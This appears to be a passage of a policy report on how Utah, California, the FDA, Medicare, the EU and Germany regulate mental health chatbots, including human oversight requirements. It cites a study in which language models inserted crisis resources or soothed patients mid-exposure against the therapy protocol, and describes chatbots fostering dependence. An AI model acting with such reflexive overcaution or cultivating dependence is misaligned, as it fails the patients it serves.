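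Utah chose conditions over a ban partly because it feared that a ban would push people towards riskier general-purpose chatbots. Slingshot's survey of its former British users gives that fear some support, since about a quarter of respondents turned to general-purpose AI after the company withdrew Ash.

The office learns from companies through regulatory mitigation agreements, which adjust how an existing rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period. ElizaChat, a Utah company that makes a mental health app for young people, signed one in 2024. TechBuzz News (2024) reported that if the app held a conversation reserved for licensed therapists, the company would have 30 days to fix the problem and would have to connect the user with one.

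ElizaChat's pilot runs in school districts and requires parental consent. The software talks with students on its own and alerts a trusted adult when it detects high risk, which puts a human on the loop. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat*, the pilot evaluates how the AI interacts with students, how well it identifies risks and how reliably it escalates them. The office gives no results there and doesn't list students' reliance on the app among the things being evaluated.

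### California's ban on AI that poses as a professional

California's AB 489, enacted in 2025, extends the state's protection of professional titles to AI. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), a company may not use any term, letter or phrase that implies a licensed person is providing the care or advice. The rule covers both a chatbot's advertising and what it tells users. Licensing boards can act against companies that develop or deploy a system that breaks the rule.

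Like Tennessee's law, AB 489 regulates claims, so a chatbot that plainly identifies itself as software can lead someone through exercises for depression without breaking it. Older California statutes forbid anyone to practise psychology or counselling without a licence, but it is less clear whether software can "practise". The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) reported continuing concern that many mental health chatbots operated "in a legal gray area".

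### How SB 903 changed

Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 903 in January 2026 to close that gap, and later gave it the same title as the Illinois act. According to CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), the first version would have barred anyone from offering therapy, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it. An early release from his office listed a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, the same maximum as in Illinois. The April version replaced those penalties with enforcement by licensing boards.

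The rule on direct contact between AI and clients changed the most.

| Version | When AI could communicate therapeutically with a client |
|---|---|
| April 7 | If the tool was consistent with FDA guidance on low-risk wellness products or clinical support software, and complied with federal health privacy law |
| June 8 | If the FDA had approved the tool for that use and it complied with privacy law; a separate clause exempted every FDA-cleared, authorised or approved tool from the whole bill |
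| September 4 (final) | If a licensed professional reviewed and approved it; or, without that approval, if the FDA had approved or cleared the tool for that use and it complied with privacy law |

In April the exception covered tools that the FDA considers low-risk, which would have allowed many wellness chatbots. By June it covered only tools that the agency had approved. Since the FDA had cleared no generative AI device for mental health, the June version was close to a complete ban on direct contact.

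Amendments in July added the words "without review and approval by a licensed professional" to the list of things AI could not do, which created another way to permit its use. They also deleted the general FDA exemption because it made the narrower one for chatbots that talk with patients redundant. The final wording, "approved or cleared", omits "authorized", which was in the June exemption and which the FDA uses for some new kinds of device. A company with a first-of-its-kind chatbot might have had to argue over that omission.

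When the bill passed, Senator Steve Padilla's office announced it under the title *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), is milder than that title suggests. Its ban on offering psychotherapy would have applied only to services provided through companion chatbots, so a CBT program with no human-like relationship might have fallen outside the ban. A separate clause would still have limited anyone who provides or facilitates psychotherapy to using AI for support tasks, except where a licensed professional approved the use or the FDA exception covered it.

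The bill also dropped emotional support, reassurance and empathy from its definition of therapeutic communication. The April version had listed all three, copying Illinois. The final version covered communication meant to diagnose or treat a disorder or concern, and excluded general wellness guidance.

Illinois accepts a professional's approval only for recommendations and treatment plans. SB 903 would also have accepted it for therapeutic decisions, conversations with clients, emotion detection, and triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care). Like Vermont's act, the bill didn't specify whether a professional had to approve each message or could approve the whole programme once. It included psychiatrists, whom Illinois's list of professionals omits.

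### The veto, and the arguments on each side

The Assembly passed the final version 74 to 1 on August 30, and the Senate agreed to it 40 to 0 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 30. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records the veto but not his reasons, which may differ from the opponents' arguments. He was willing to regulate chatbots in other ways. On September 10 he had signed SB 1119, which adds protections for minors who use companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

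Both votes exceeded the two-thirds of each house needed for an override, but overrides are rare, and the two-year session closed at the end of November.

Newsom also signed AB 1979 in the same session. The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026), a guide to what the state's therapists may use AI for, covers both AB 1979 and the veto.

Four organisations sponsored SB 903: a health workers' union, a group representing behavioural health agencies, and the professional associations of the state's psychologists and its marriage and family therapists. The two professional associations told the Assembly committee that the bill would ensure "a human in the loop overseeing the use of AI". They argued that AI lacks clinical judgement and accountability and can't reliably recognise a crisis, whereas licensed professionals answer to a board. The sponsors' members do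 work that AI might replace, so they have a stake in the bill, but they may still be right about crises.

Padilla's office also said clinicians were concerned that clients would rely too much on chatbots. The bill would have done little about this directly. It would have required clinicians to use AI in a clinically appropriate way, but it would not have required the professional who approved a chatbot to check how often a client used it or whether the client had stopped talking to anyone else.

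The opponents included two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, as well as the telehealth group ATA Action and the state's hospital and medical associations. Most asked for amendments rather than the bill's defeat. TechNet and the chamber told the Senate committee in April that clinicians increasingly give clients tools for guided journaling, goal tracking and structured reflection between sessions. They feared the bill would effectively prohibit these tools even when a clinician kept full responsibility for care.

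Some evidence suggests that such tools help. The Assembly committee cited a study in which people who used the Wysa chatbot's support tools between sessions were three times more likely to complete therapy sessions. That study was a service evaluation, and people who used the tools may already have been more committed to therapy.

The hospitals and doctors argued that licensing law already prohibits psychotherapy by AI, and that the bill would restrict screening and scheduling tools that direct patients to the right care at the right time. They were objecting to the June version, which barred AI from judging how urgently someone needed therapy. The final bill allowed such judgments with a professional's approval. Without approval, software could also book appointments, suggest that someone in serious distress see a professional, and administer and score standard questionnaires.

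The access argument still has force after those changes. Suppose a patient fills in a clinic's depression questionnaire at midnight on a Friday and her score indicates severe depression. Under the final bill, software could have scored her answers and sent them to a clinician, but it could not have moved her up the waiting list until a licensed professional approved, which might not have happened until Monday. Boyd had hoped for almost exactly this kind of tool in Utah, one that helps clinicians see which patients need attention sooner.

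However, a clinic without AI also leaves Friday's questionnaires until Monday, so requiring clinician sign-off would have made intake slower than unsupervised software could make it, but not necessarily slower than it is now. Without sign-off, software could also wrongly rate a patient as low-risk and leave her waiting, with nobody checking the rating. The passages that the two committees quote from the opponents' letters give no estimate of the delay, so it is hard to tell whether it would have been hours or weeks. It might have been very short for a clinic with staff on call.

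### The example app in Utah and California

Version A, the wellness coach, is probably a mental health chatbot under Utah law, because it leads CBT exercises in open conversation and a reasonable user would expect that to help with anxiety or depression. Version B, the AI therapist, certainly is one. Both can operate if they follow the rules on disclosure, data and advertising, but the company behind version B has much more reason to file a safety policy because it openly offers the services of licensed professionals.

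Whether HB 452 covers version C, which the clinic supplies, depends on how closely the clinician supervises it. Utah's definition of generative AI covers systems that work "with limited or no human oversight". If the clinician approves every reply, HB 452 probably doesn't apply. If she reads a sample of transcripts each week, it probably does, and the company needs the client's consent before it shares the conversations with her.

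The woman who opens the app every night would notice few of these protections. In version A or B, she sees the AI notice once, and again only if she asks. If the company has filed a policy, it has committed to putting her health ahead of engagement. If it hasn't, HB 452 doesn't require it to notice signs that she is withdrawing from other people, such as no longer calling her sister.

In California, AB 489 allows version A as long as neither the marketing nor the chatbot implies that a licensed person is giving the advice. Version B is a harder case because "AI therapist" suggests a profession but also makes clear that no human is involved. The company would also face the hospitals' argument that unlicensed psychotherapy is already illegal, whether a person or a chatbot provides it.

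A clinic can give its clients version C, subject to clinicians' ordinary professional duties. An earlier law, AB 3030, requires a clinic to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and to explain how to reach a human. The clinic can omit the label if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. California therefore gives clinics a mild incentive to have a provider review these messages, but doesn't require it.

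SB 903 would have barred the company from selling version B as therapy. It would also have required the clinic to get a professional's approval, or use an FDA-cleared product, before version C led CBT exercises to treat a client's depression. Comfort at night might not have needed approval, because the final definition no longer included reassurance and empathy. That is probably the part that matters most for the woman who can't stop using the app.

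## When does the FDA treat a mental health chatbot as a medical device?

The FDA treats a chatbot as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a mental health condition. The maker usually needs the agency's authorisation before selling a device, although the FDA does not enforce this requirement for some low-risk devices. Most mental health apps do not go through authorisation because their makers sell them as wellness products. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a briefing paper for outside advisers, reports that the agency had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of them a generative chatbot, in a market of tens of thousands of apps.

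### Intended use

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device mainly by its purpose. A product counts if its maker intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. Software can meet this definition too.

Under federal regulations, the FDA can infer a chatbot's intended use from what the company says about it and how the company designs and distributes it, so a disclaimer doesn't settle whether the chatbot is a medical device. If an app's terms deny that it treats anything, but the app scores each user for depression and then assigns exercises to match, the FDA could use that design as evidence of an intention to treat.

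General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the definition of a medical device because it depends on the maker's purpose, not the user's. Widespread use of ChatGPT for emotional support doesn't by itself show that OpenAI intends it as a treatment.

### Wellness products and low-risk devices

Congress excluded software from the definition of a device if its maker intends it to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to a disease or condition. The FDA goes further in its guidance on general wellness products, revised on January 6, 2026. If a company makes only wellness claims and its product poses little risk, the agency doesn't examine whether the product is a device. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker of the agency's actions, reports that a company may claim to help with stress management, but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder disqualifies the product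 from this policy.

The guidance's risk test fits chatbots badly. The test is whether a product is invasive or implanted, or uses technology such as lasers that could hurt people without specific controls. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user could also hurt someone, but the FDA has not explained how the test applies to such a chatbot. Moen points out that the revised text does not mention AI.

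The FDA can also consider a product a device but choose not to enforce the rules, a practice called enforcement discretion. The briefing paper gives two mental health examples. One is software that offers people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a "skill of the day" to use when they feel more anxious. The other is software that sends educational information, reminders or encouragement to people recovering from addiction. Although both products serve patients, the FDA does not review them because they pose little risk. A chatbot that composes its own replies is harder to place in this group because nobody can check its advice in advance.

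A separate exclusion covers some software that supports clinicians' decisions. A chatbot that talks with patients can't rely on it.

Version A of the example app, the wellness coach, probably stays outside device law if its company promises only to ease stress and build better habits. Its CBT exercises make that slightly less likely because therapists use CBT to treat depression and anxiety, though people also use its techniques for ordinary worries. An advertisement featuring a customer who overcame depression would make it far less likely.

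### Risk class and route to market

Once the FDA decides to regulate a product, the company's obligations depend on the product's risk class. Class I devices pose the least risk and generally need no review before sale, though their makers must still register them and report problems. For a new type of class II device, the FDA usually sets "special controls", such as clinical data, software testing or specific label warnings. Class III devices pose the most risk and need the strongest evidence.

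| Route | When it applies | What the company must show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket notification, or 510(k) | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is as safe and effective as the existing one | Rejoyn, an app for depression |
| De Novo classification | Low to moderate risk, with no similar device | Safety and effectiveness, under controls for the new type | EndeavorRx, a video game for children with ADHD |
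| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, without relying on another device | Flow FL-100, a brain-stimulation headset for depression |

The FDA "clears" a device through 510(k), "approves" it through premarket approval and "grants" a De Novo request. The term "authorises" covers all three. A first-of-its-kind chatbot would probably take the De Novo route, so the omission of "authorized" from SB 903's exception could have mattered.

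Version B, the AI therapist, is almost certainly a device. The FDA uses "AI therapists" as an example of a new kind of digital mental health device. The company behind Version B would struggle to find a similar existing device, because the category for computerised behavioural therapy covers prescription software that adds to a clinician's care, while people download Version B on their own. The company would need a De Novo grant, or premarket approval if the FDA judged the risk to be high, before it could lawfully sell the app.

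Version C is also a device if its maker says that it treats depression alongside a therapist's care. The maker could try the 510(k) route by comparing version C with Rejoyn, but it would have to show that open conversation raises no new kind of safety question compared with fixed lessons, which would be hard. If the maker claims only that the app helps clients practise skills their therapists have taught, the FDA might leave it alone, as it does the "skill of the day" software, but comforting someone at night goes well beyond practising those skills.

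### How the authorised devices differ from chatbots

The FDA has authorised digital products for conditions that include ADHD, insomnia, substance use disorders, depression and anxiety. Earlier products include reSET for substance use, Somryst for insomnia and NightWare for sleep disturbed by nightmares. On July 30, 2026, the agency cleared Motivista for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. Each product treats a specific condition, and most need a prescription.

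Rejoyn, one such product, bears little resemblance to a chatbot. The FDA cleared it for adults with major depression who already take an antidepressant and remain under a clinician's care. Patients spend six weeks on set exercises and short lessons based on CBT, then have four more weeks to revisit the lessons, with no new material, according to Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy. Stanza, which treats the chronic pain condition fibromyalgia, has 42 daily sessions in eight chapters.

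Every Rejoyn patient gets the same material, so a trial tests what later patients will see. A generative chatbot writes new replies for each person, so a trial can test only a sample of what it might say. Fixed programmes like Rejoyn also end, so someone using one every night would soon run out of new material, whereas a chatbot can keep talking for as long as the person wants.

The evidence behind these devices is not always strong. The FDA cleared Rejoyn after a main trial in which depression scores fell by 9.03 points with the app and by 7.25 with a sham version. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057), though some secondary measures passed it.

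The FDA had authorised no generative AI device for a mental health condition when Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, checked the agency's list of 1,614 AI devices on September 29, 2026. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, had earlier said the same. This very probably remained true in early December, since the agency had only just finished collecting comments on how to evaluate generative devices. The FDA's briefing paper made the broader claim that none of its more than 1,200 authorised AI devices was for mental health, but Moen found six AI aids for diagnosing autism on the agency's list.

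### The questions put to the advisory committee

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to judge generative AI devices for mental health. The committee includes physicians, psychologists and computer scientists, and its advice doesn't bind the agency. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said the meeting would not cover broadly available generative AI tools.

The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical patient with major depression who keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software. A clinician prescribes a chatbot that imitates a conversation with a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home. The agency then asked what would change if the company sold the product without a prescription, let it diagnose people, expanded it to other conditions or offered it to patients aged 21 and under.

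| Hypothetical product | Committee's reaction | What members wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription chatbot for adults with diagnosed depression | Real benefits for access, with substantial risks | A clinician's evaluation first, and trials with strong comparators |
| The same chatbot without a prescription | Conceivable for mild depression only | Results as good as supervised use, and a reliable check on the diagnosis |
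| Chatbot that diagnoses and treats depression by itself | Much riskier | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, and a way to stop use when risk is high |
| Chatbot that diagnoses and treats several conditions by itself | The highest risk | A very high standard of evidence and long-term research |
| Any of these for patients aged 21 and under | Strong discomfort unless a clinician prescribes and supervises it | Large paediatric trials, limits on use, and designs for each age group |

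The risk rises from the first row to the fourth because the software takes over more of the clinician's judgement. A person who feels sad might have depression, a thyroid problem or a drinking problem, and members thought current AI could not reliably rule out the alternatives.

### Evidence before and after authorisation

Members thought waiting lists were poor comparison groups. People who know they are waiting for treatment may not improve much, so almost any attention can look effective beside them. The Therabot trial would have fallen short on this point because it compared its users with people on a waiting list. The FDA prefers a sham app that matches the real one in everything except the therapy, because people in mental health trials often improve on a placebo. Such a sham is hard to build for a chatbot, since people may take comfort from a warm, attentive one and stop using a cold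 one.

According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), committee members also wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible and to measure how well patients function in daily life, not just their depression questionnaire scores. They asked for the rate of missed safety events and for testing that begins under a clinician's oversight. For non-prescription products, they wanted independent investigators and a substantial period of follow-up. The FDA's published summaries don't give a minimum number of months, so a company planning a trial has to guess how long to follow patients.

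The committee wanted clinicians to address suicide risk by evaluating each patient and agreeing on a plan for worsening symptoms before prescribing the device. Members also discussed a button that would connect the patient to further help with a single tap. They saw missed or misread signs of harm as a major risk. Counting missed cases therefore matters as much as having the button, because a patient who never presses it depends on the software to detect those signs.

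After authorisation, members wanted companies to watch for declining performance, track patterns of use, give clinicians and patients a clear way to report harm, and keep the product within its intended use. They also wanted prescribers to be able to see how their patients use it.

### What the committee advised on clinicians and dependence

A prescription requirement means a clinician must prescribe the chatbot before treatment starts, but there is no human in the loop afterwards because nobody approves its replies before the patient sees them. The committee's proposal to share usage data with the prescriber comes closer to a human on the loop, who monitors the system without approving each reply.

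Committee members worried that companies could satisfy oversight rules without providing meaningful oversight. Omer Liran, a psychiatrist on the committee, asked how to stop companies from claiming to have a human in the loop when they have too few staff. Chase Chick, whose company Gray Sky AI uses licensed counsellors to step into risky conversations, replied that rules should require enough professionals for the number of users and hold licence holders accountable when they fall short. Few of the state laws described above contain anything like his proposed staffing requirement.

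The committee addressed dependence more directly than most of those laws do. It listed overuse, dependence and unhealthy one-sided attachments to humanlike chatbots among the risks. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records proposals for overuse warnings on the label and for devices that monitor and limit screen time. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist who spoke at the meeting, described patients whose attachment to AI had undermined their plans to see more people. A few clinical anecdotes can't show how common such displacement is.

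Some members doubted that warnings would achieve much. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told them that people often ignore frequent alerts. Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist on the committee, argued that reminders alone can't overcome people's tendency to trust a machine, and that regulators may have to limit what the software does.

If the FDA adopted all this advice, the woman who opens the app every night would be better protected in version B or a version C sold as treatment, because someone would be tracking her use and the prescriber could see it. In version A, device law would not require the company to track her use or show it to a prescriber.

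### What the FDA has done since the meeting

By the autumn of 2026 the FDA had issued no guidance on digital mental health devices. It plans to issue guidance on clinical evidence for them, but Moen found it on the agency's "under construction" list, which gives no publication dates. The broader guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft from January 2025. By September the agency had started a pilot and published a discussion paper on generative AI, so Moen's conclusion that month that nothing public had followed the meeting is right only about mental health guidance.

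The TEMPO pilot lets selected companies supply devices before the FDA has authorised them, in return for data on how patients fare. Depression and anxiety are among the eligible conditions. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* requires that patients be receiving clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and that the device not pose a potential for serious risk. The company must later use the data to seek ordinary authorisation. The agency expects to choose up to about ten companies for each of four clinical areas.

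Two mental health companies had joined by late August 2026. MedTech Dive reported that Limbic will offer Unpacked, an AI voice agent that delivers CBT by phone with a clinician overseeing the service. SonderMind will offer an app to use alongside therapy or medication. Unpacked appears to be the first generative AI device to do substantial clinical work in the United States with the FDA's explicit knowledge, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes*.

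The pilot does not amount to authorisation. When the FDA chose the first company, it stated in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it had not yet evaluated whether the pilot's devices work for these uses. SonderMind's app isn't for people who are suicidal, manic or psychotic, so its results will provide little evidence about the patients who most worried the committee. TEMPO also waives only the FDA's own requirements, so a therapist in Illinois who used Unpacked with a client would apparently still break the state's ban on therapeutic communication by AI.

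On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in all medical devices. The agency proposes ranking each function by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), functions that patients use directly may need tighter controls because patients are less likely than clinicians to spot a mistake. A chatbot that treats depression by itself would rank high on both independence and potential harm.

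The agency is also considering competence tests that borrow from how medicine evaluates and credentials human clinicians. For a therapy chatbot, that might mean assessing how it handles many simulated patients instead of inspecting fixed content. The comment period closed on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice. The agency's paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so its proposals are not yet binding.

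### What Medicare pays for

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, created three billing codes for digital mental health treatment in its physician payment rules for 2025. G0552 pays a clinician for supplying a device and teaching the patient to use it. G0553 covers the first 20 minutes a month that the clinician spends managing the treatment, including reviewing data from the device, and G0554 covers each further 20 minutes.

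These codes apply only to devices that the FDA has cleared or granted through De Novo in particular categories. At first the only category was computerised behavioural therapy, and from 2026 the codes also cover digital therapy for ADHD. The clinician must order the device as part of a mental health treatment plan. To bill for monthly management, the clinician must also communicate with the patient or a caregiver at least once that month.

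A clinic therefore couldn't bill these codes for version C until the FDA had authorised it. After that, the codes would pay for a clinician to review usage and talk with the patient every month, which might help the woman who no longer calls her sister. But they don't require any response to heavy use, and they don't pay for a chatbot used without a clinician. Bradley Karlin, of a federal health research agency, told the committee that insurers generally don't yet cover stand-alone conversational tools.

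TEMPO companies can also earn money through ACCESS, a Medicare payment model whose patients receive their devices. ACCESS gives providers recurring payments for managing a condition and rewards measurable improvement. According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, clinicians who use a TEMPO device must tell patients that it is part of a pilot and obtain enhanced consent. A payment tied to symptom scores could still reward an app that patients had become dependent on, if their scores improved.

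### Criticism from both directions

Diana Zuckerman, head of the National Center for Health Research, told the committee that the FDA's line between wellness tools and devices is flawed because vulnerable users can quickly move from a mild problem to a crisis. When that happens to someone using version A, the app's legal classification stays the same because its maker's claims haven't changed. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, a group for young people with chronic conditions, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices because many young people already use them for mental health support.

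A Slingshot AI representative defended the wellness route, arguing that a well-designed product such as Ash can be low-risk, that existing policy already deals with the main dangers, and that the app repeatedly tells users it can't diagnose them. Ash may well be safe, but the wellness route doesn't require a company to prove that, and a careless competitor can use the same route with the same disclaimer.

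Developers, by contrast, complain that device review is too slow. The review of Rejoyn, whose content was fixed, took 338 days. A company that updated a chatbot every month would have released about eleven updates by the end of such a review. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that existing rules predate generative AI (*Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*). Woebot closed while still seeking approval, which shows that delay can put a small company out of business, but not how much the FDA was to blame.

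The FDA handles software updates mainly through the predetermined change control plan. A company describes future updates in its application, along with their limits and how it will test them, and can then make those updates without a new submission. This works best when the company controls its software, but many chatbots run on a general model from another developer, which may change it for reasons unrelated to therapy. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, still wants wider use of these plans, as well as joint federal and state sandboxes where companies could test products under supervision.

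Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot team, proposed that developers continuously test their own systems while the FDA audits how they do it. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the agency too often authorises products first and looks for problems later. This disagreement matters more now because the FDA is considering accepting greater uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That exchange is reasonable only if the monitoring happens, but FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* suggests that the agency may need new legal powers to carry it out, and Zuckerman doubted that the agency has the staff.

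FDA review can be both too slow and too easy to avoid. A company that claims its chatbot treats depression may face a year of review, while another that claims the same chatbot eases stress may face none. Faster review would help the first company but would give the second no reason to apply.

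## How do the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia regulate such software?

The European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia, like the United States, decide whether a mental health app is a medical device mainly by what its maker says it is for. The EU also has a general AI law, the AI Act, whose rules on manipulation and disclosure apply even to chatbots that aren't medical devices. The UK and Australia have no equivalent law.

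### How the EU decides what counts as a device

The main EU law on medical devices is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. It covers software that the maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating a disease. The regulation defines the intended purpose by the label, the instructions, the promotional or sales material and the maker's clinical evaluation. The FDA can also consider how a company designs and distributes a product, so in principle a company that words its claims carefully has slightly more room to avoid device regulation in the EU than in the United States.

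To interpret these terms, regulators and companies use the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), which representatives of all the member states endorsed. The group revised it in June 2025, as the European Commission announced in *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means.

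To count as a device under a working text of the revision, dated May 2025, software must do more with data than store it, transmit it or run a simple search, must do so for the benefit of individual patients, and must have a medical purpose. A chatbot that composes a reply to one person's message easily passes the first test and usually the second, so its status depends on whether it has a medical purpose. One example of a device in the text is an app that assesses and manages depression through questionnaires and picks exercises and videos to suit each patient. Fitness apps and ordinary messaging software aren't devices.

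The same text states that the risk of harm does not affect whether software is a device. Risk matters only afterwards, when the maker works out the product's class. A chatbot that regularly gave dangerous advice to suicidal users would still fall outside device law if its maker had never claimed a medical purpose.

Guidance from June 2025 treats platforms that distribute device software, including app stores, as economic operators with their own obligations under the regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *New MDCG guidelines put online stores and software developers on the medtech* (2025). This helps to catch uncertified apps that openly claim to treat depression, but not those that avoid the claim.

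### Rule 11 and the value of a specialist

The regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Under Rule 11, software that provides information people use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that fits none of these descriptions is in class I.

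A literal reading of Rule 11 might put much depression software in class III, because a wrong decision about a severely depressed person can end in suicide. The Coordination Group treats depression as a serious condition but not a critical one, which keeps most such software in lower classes. In its examples, the class depends heavily on who makes the decision.

| What the software does | Class | Reason |
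|---|---|---|
| Scores depression from symptoms that the patient reports | IIb | It diagnoses a serious condition |
| Produces results from which a specialist chooses the cognitive therapy | IIa | It informs a specialist's decision |
| Diagnoses the patient and adapts the depression treatment by itself | III | Its own diagnosis steers the treatment (Rule 22) |

Putting a specialist between the software's output and the treatment moves the product down two classes, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep a human involved. But the specialist's job in the example is to choose the therapy, and the guidance doesn't specify whether she chooses once or every week. It also doesn't require her to notice how much the patient uses the software.

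### What classes IIa and IIb demand of a maker

The maker of a class I device declares for itself that the product meets the rules. From class IIa upwards, a notified body must check this. Notified bodies are testing organisations, many of them private companies, that national governments designate. The maker needs a quality management system, technical documentation, a clinical evaluation and a person responsible for regulatory compliance. Once the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years, and the maker can put the CE mark on the product.

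The notified body then audits the company at least once a year. The company must monitor the product on the market, report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days, and write a periodic safety report at least every two years in class IIa and every year in class IIb. The notified body reads only a sample of the technical files for class IIa and IIb devices, but a company with one product will have its file read in either class. For a small chatbot company, the main increase in regulation is therefore between class I and class IIa.

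The regulation doesn't mention dependence, but it does require makers to identify undesirable side effects and weigh them against the benefits. Being unable to stop using the software is arguably such a side effect. A conscientious notified body could ask for data on heavy use, but it would be relying on a general clause, and a company could argue that heavy use shows the treatment is popular.

Clinical evidence is probably the harder requirement to meet, since a maker may claim only what its evidence supports. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that only 16% of chatbot interventions built on large language models had been rigorously tested for clinical efficacy. It also cites a meta-analysis which found that the benefits of chatbots had largely disappeared three months after treatment.

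Their own experiment suggests that a certifier could easily test for the wrong thing. They gave four models 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a trauma therapy in which patients deliberately revisit a painful memory, and 146 CBT exercises. The models were almost perfect at acknowledging feelings. At the highest level of severity, however, three of the four scored between 0.22 and 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. They calmed patients in the middle of an exposure exercise, or inserted crisis resources where the protocol called for staying with the memory. A panel of three AI judges scored the responses, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, habits such as offering crisis resources could help a chatbot pass a check on crisis referrals while contributing to its failure as therapy.

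### A certified product and Germany's way of paying for it

Deprexis, made by the Hamburg company GAIA, is a CE-marked online programme for adults with depression, based mainly on CBT. It imitates a conversation, but the user picks from prepared answers and the programme uses them to choose the next prepared passage. A 2020 meta-analysis by Conal Twomey and colleagues, one of whom worked for GAIA, pooled 12 randomised trials and found a moderate reduction in symptoms compared with control groups (an effect size of 0.51).

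Germany's public health insurers pay for deprexis as a digital health application, or DiGA. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) keeps the list of these products and has three months to decide on an application. A product must already have a CE mark, be in class I, IIa or, since 2024, IIb, and show a positive effect on care. If the evidence isn't ready, BfArM can list a class I or IIa product provisionally for a year while the maker runs a study. The maker sets the price in the first year and then negotiates it with the insurers. BfArM listed deprexis permanently in February 2021.

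A doctor or psychotherapist prescribes the product, or the patient applies to the insurer with proof of a diagnosis. A prescription usually covers 90 days. A patient who wants to continue needs another prescription or approval, which gives a clinician or insurer a chance to ask how the patient is doing. This is one of the few arrangements anywhere that require a person to approve continued use, although its purpose is to control spending.

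German law also requires makers to collect data on how long and how often patients use these products, and on patients' satisfaction and health. Regulators wanted the data mainly because many patients stop early, but it would also show who was using a product every night.

### When the AI Act treats a device as high-risk

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), a medical device that is itself an AI system, or that uses AI as a safety component, is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. AI therapy software in class IIa or above therefore counts as high-risk, and class I software generally doesn't. A wellness chatbot isn't a medical device, so it can't become high-risk under Article 6(1).

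Software can also be high-risk under the Act if its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III, which includes emotion recognition from biometric data. An app that analyses a caller's voice to infer sadness could therefore be high-risk even if it makes no medical claim. An app that infers it from typed words wouldn't be high-risk on this ground, because text isn't biometric data.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, meaning organisations or professionals that use the system in their work, to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

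Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each reply before a patient sees it, so a therapy chatbot would satisfy it if a person monitored the system and could intervene. The article is mainly about errors, and its warning about automation bias concerns the overseer's reliance on the software, not the patient's. A clinic could therefore comply fully, with every reply clinically sound, even if a patient gave up her friends for the chatbot.

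Article 14's requirement for human oversight is hard to apply where there is no clinic. Someone who uses a treatment app at home isn't a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The company would probably have to provide the oversight. It might argue that the user can oversee the system herself because she can stop the conversation at any time, but a user who is dependent on the app can't do that.

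### What chatbots must tell users in the EU

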